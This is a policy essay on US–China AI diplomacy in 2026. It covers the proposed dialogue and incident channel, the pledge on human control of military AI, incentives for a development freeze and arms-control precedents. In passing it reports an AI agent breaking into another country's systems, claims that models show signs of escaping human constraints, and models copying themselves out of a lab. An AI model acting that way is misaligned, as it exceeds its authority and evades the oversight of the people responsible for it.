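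At the Washington summit on 24 September, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) presents as a sign that he was open to some limits. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", apparently meaning free of new restrictions. After the summit, Trump said that they "didn't spend that much time talking about it".

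The White House published the results late the next day, and China's State Council followed on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed on its "establishment" |
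| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts are close enough that officials probably negotiated them line by line. They differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the State Council kept calling it AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American change. The talks are about AI in general, whichever name is used.

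Neither government promised to limit anything or allow any verification. Even the incident channel was only an outline. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger its use, or what each side would have to tell the other.

On 26 September, the day the Chinese text appeared, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to other things he considers hoaxes, including climate change, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also ruled out working with China on the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

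This last point may be as hard to settle as the question of speed. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Kratsios had already rejected a very similar proposal.

### What did November produce?

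Neither government appears to have published anything about the AI dialogue itself. A round may have taken place in private, but China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries' new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November, so one might expect it to have announced a successful AI meeting too. The incident channel was also unfinished. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two countries "are establishing" it, according to an 11 November report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

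Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might require only that a general approve the campaign in which the drone flies.

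The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the pledge, but it reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. The pledge seems to go further than a November 2024 understanding in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

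Trump wrote in September that the country needed no AI guardrails other than himself. He softened a little in Shenzhen, where he said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same trip he told other Pacific leaders the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

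### Who would gain from a freeze?

The country that is behind has an obvious reason to want a freeze, which is that it will probably lose the race. Suppose a government values winning safely at 1, living safely under its rival's lead at 0.2, a disaster at 0, and an agreement that keeps the two countries level at 0.6. If it expects to win with probability p, and expects the race to end in disaster with probability d, then racing is worth

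(1 − d) × (p + 0.2(1 − p))

Suppose both governments think the United States has an 80% chance of winning. A race with no risk of disaster would then be worth 0.84 to the United States and 0.36 to China. China would therefore prefer the agreement even if it thought racing was safe, but the United States would prefer it only if it thought the risk of disaster was above about 29%.

Now suppose that Chinese leaders privately give themselves a 60% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.68 to them before accounting for the risk of disaster, and they too will refuse the agreement unless they put that risk above about 12%. Both governments can be optimistic at once because their estimates don't have to add up to 100%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a deal could become possible if the governments come to fear disaster more, or if at least one of them becomes less sure of winning.

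The calculation assumes that an agreement would leave the countries level. Many agreements would not. If the United States has a six-month lead, which is at the upper end of Neo Research's estimate, the type of limit makes a large difference:

| Type of limit | Effect on a six-month American lead | Who would object more |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries stop where they are | The gap remains for as long as the freeze lasts | China |
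| Both may reach today's American level but not pass it | China closes the gap in about six months | United States |
| Both continue at half their present speed | The gap grows to about twelve months | China |
| Both get the same maximum amount of compute | The country with more compute gives up more | United States |

(The third row assumes that Chinese companies have to do their own work. If they can copy published American methods, the gap may not grow.)

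This may help explain why a "speed limit" sounded worse in Beijing than in San Francisco, especially coming from Amodei, who also wanted to deny China chips. Babic, a University of Hong Kong professor whom Forlini quotes, called Amodei's letter an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead".

Beijing would probably find a common ceiling, combined with relief from chip controls, easier to accept. To Washington, those terms would mean giving up its lead and then selling China the hardware to overtake it. Trump has said that the United States is leading "by a lot" and will keep it that way. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties. Democrats are more worried about AI than Trump is, but they have attacked him for being too friendly with Xi. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, called Trump's summit with Xi and Vladimir Putin in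 Shenzhen "a historic embarrassment". Trump could sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but a later president could withdraw from it just as easily.

### Why Beijing may see no need for a deal

China's response to Amodei's letter suggests that its leaders do not fear losing the race. If they did, they would presumably have welcomed the letter, at least as a starting point for negotiation. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Fortune that AI is a rare chance for Xi to reshape the technological balance of power, and that China "does not need U.S. permission" to speed up or slow down.

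This position could be sensible for several reasons. China may expect to close the gap, because its best models are only months behind. It has also ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy. Bessent says this is because China is trying to build its own supply, though he adds that it is probably many years behind. If American companies slow down on their own, China gets part of what an agreement would give it without conceding anything. And an agreement might not bring it better chips, since Washington has tightened its chip controls during a diplomatic thaw.

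The nuclear talks in Shenzhen give this view some support. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February, and Trump wants a new one that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If China will not freeze its nuclear arsenal while it is behind, it may not freeze its AI development either.

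Chinese leaders also appear to take the danger seriously. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Fortune that Xi wants a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety", although the two countries do not yet agree on which models to test, or how. The November essay in *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion and said that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Publishing an essay commits the party to little, but officials across China read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks, and a government that wanted to dismiss the subject as American fear-mongering would be unlikely to print it.

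The evidence is consistent with a government that would like rules on AI safety but sees no reason to give up its chance of catching up to get them. Such a government is less willing to accept a truce than the follower in the calculation above, which would take almost any.

### What earlier arms agreements suggest

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from mines to reactors. Inspection would have been easier because nuclear plants were large and few, and any plant the authority didn't run would have been a violation in itself. But only the United States had the bomb, and under the plan it would have kept it until the new system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto over punishments or to open its territory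 as widely as the plan required. It abstained when the UN's atomic commission approved the plan that December, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949. The plan failed because the two countries disagreed over whether disarmament or international control should come first, and because the Soviet Union expected to catch up.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded partly because it required much less of the countries that drafted it. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear weapons, promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, and agreed that others should not have any. In exchange, other countries got access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not arm. Inspectors could measure the nuclear material a member declared but were poorly equipped to find what it hid, and they missed Iraq's secret programme until after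 the 1991 Gulf War. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. On this precedent, the United States and China would find it far easier to keep dangerous AI from third parties than to restrain themselves, but the race to superintelligence is mostly between the two of them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. Biological weapons need only modest laboratories, which look much like those that make vaccines, so nobody had a good way to check compliance. Governments agreed anyway because they thought they were giving up little. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, having concluded that they had little military use. The Soviet Union signed, helped to administer the treaty, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked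 from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after defectors had described it. Governments could cheat in the same way on a ban on AI research if it lacked inspections, and they would be more tempted to, because few people doubt that superintelligence would be useful to militaries.

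In the most recent case, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text. Agreement became possible because governments left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules. There are no rules to verify yet, and compliance will be hard to verify once there are, because the same drone can fly with or without a person approving each shot, depending on its software.

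Large AI training runs are easier to find than biological weapons laboratories and, for now, not much harder to find than nuclear plants. Poor verification is therefore a smaller obstacle to an AI agreement than it was to a reliable ban on biological weapons. The difficulty looks more like the one the Baruch Plan faced in 1946. The leader wants to keep its advantage during the transition, and the follower expects to do better by waiting. But AI also carries a risk of losing control, which had no equivalent in 1946, and the bargain would change if both governments took that risk seriously.

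### Would voters support a slowdown?

Americans are more worried than their president. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data reports that figure in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), which compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one.

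These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still not want Chinese inspectors in Texas, or may want the United States to slow down only if China does. People also vote on other issues. Transformer's analysis of the November elections found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

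Chinese opinion seems different. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Xi faces no election in any case. Public pressure is therefore likely to push Washington towards an agreement more than it pushes Beijing. That might make negotiations more likely to start but weaken the American position in them.

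Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt something like its proposal, and roughly even odds that the deal would then hold until 2040. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 2.5% to 10% that something like Plan A both starts and lasts that long. They come from the plan's own proponents, who have more reason than most people to be hopeful about it. A smaller or later agreement would be more likely, and a frightening accident could change the odds within days.

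### Which smaller steps are on offer?

The easiest step is to finish the incident channel, which would not require either country to give up any capability. Officials would have to define an incident, name the people who answer at each end, and set a deadline for a warning. The definition could cover an AI agent that breaks into the other country's systems, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, and a model that copies itself out of a laboratory. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI channel would let a government explain that an intrusion was an accident before the other side mistook it for an attack. Like Australia's planned reporting duty, the channel would work better if laboratories also had to monitor their own agents.

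The military pledge needs a common text. The two governments could publish it in English and Chinese, and define which decisions count as major and what a human must do before approving one. Nobody could verify compliance inside a command centre, but a clear rule would give officers a reason to refuse an order to automate a launch decision. It would also give each government specific grounds for complaint if the other's forces broke it.

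Cooperation against third parties comes next. Before the September summit, Chen expected the leaders to explore principles for stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI to attack financial systems or critical infrastructure, which neither country wants. Amodei's minimum, a promise not to develop biological weapons with AI, would also fit here, since both countries have already joined the Biological Weapons Convention. This part of the agenda most resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could get American and Chinese specialists used to testing models for the same dangerous abilities, which any larger agreement would require.

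After that, the governments could try to agree on the tests. Triolo lists questions that are still open, including what role government should play and which models to test. Scientists from both countries could run the same tests on models that anyone can download, so neither country would have to reveal secrets. If the results matched, each government would have more reason to believe the other's warnings about a closed model.

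MIRI's researchers suggest that countries exchange confidential data on large AI projects and data centres every year. This would be considerably harder, because each country would be giving its rival a list of targets at a time when analysts openly discuss sabotage. In return, both would have a baseline that inspectors could later use to check for missing chips. A joint trial of monitoring equipment would complement the exchange, starting with one civilian data centre in each country and placing no limits on what the companies did there. The trial would show whether the sensors still worked when a capable adversary tried to fool them.

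An actual limit is the hardest step. The least demanding version might be a pause of a few months on the largest new training runs, with a fixed end date and the monitored sites open to both sides. It would slow each country's progress a little and let each see whether the other kept its word. A longer limit would depend on terms that neither government has discussed in public, above all whether China would be allowed to catch up during it. Trump and Xi have another chance to talk at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so the meeting will probably bring progress on the first step or two at most.
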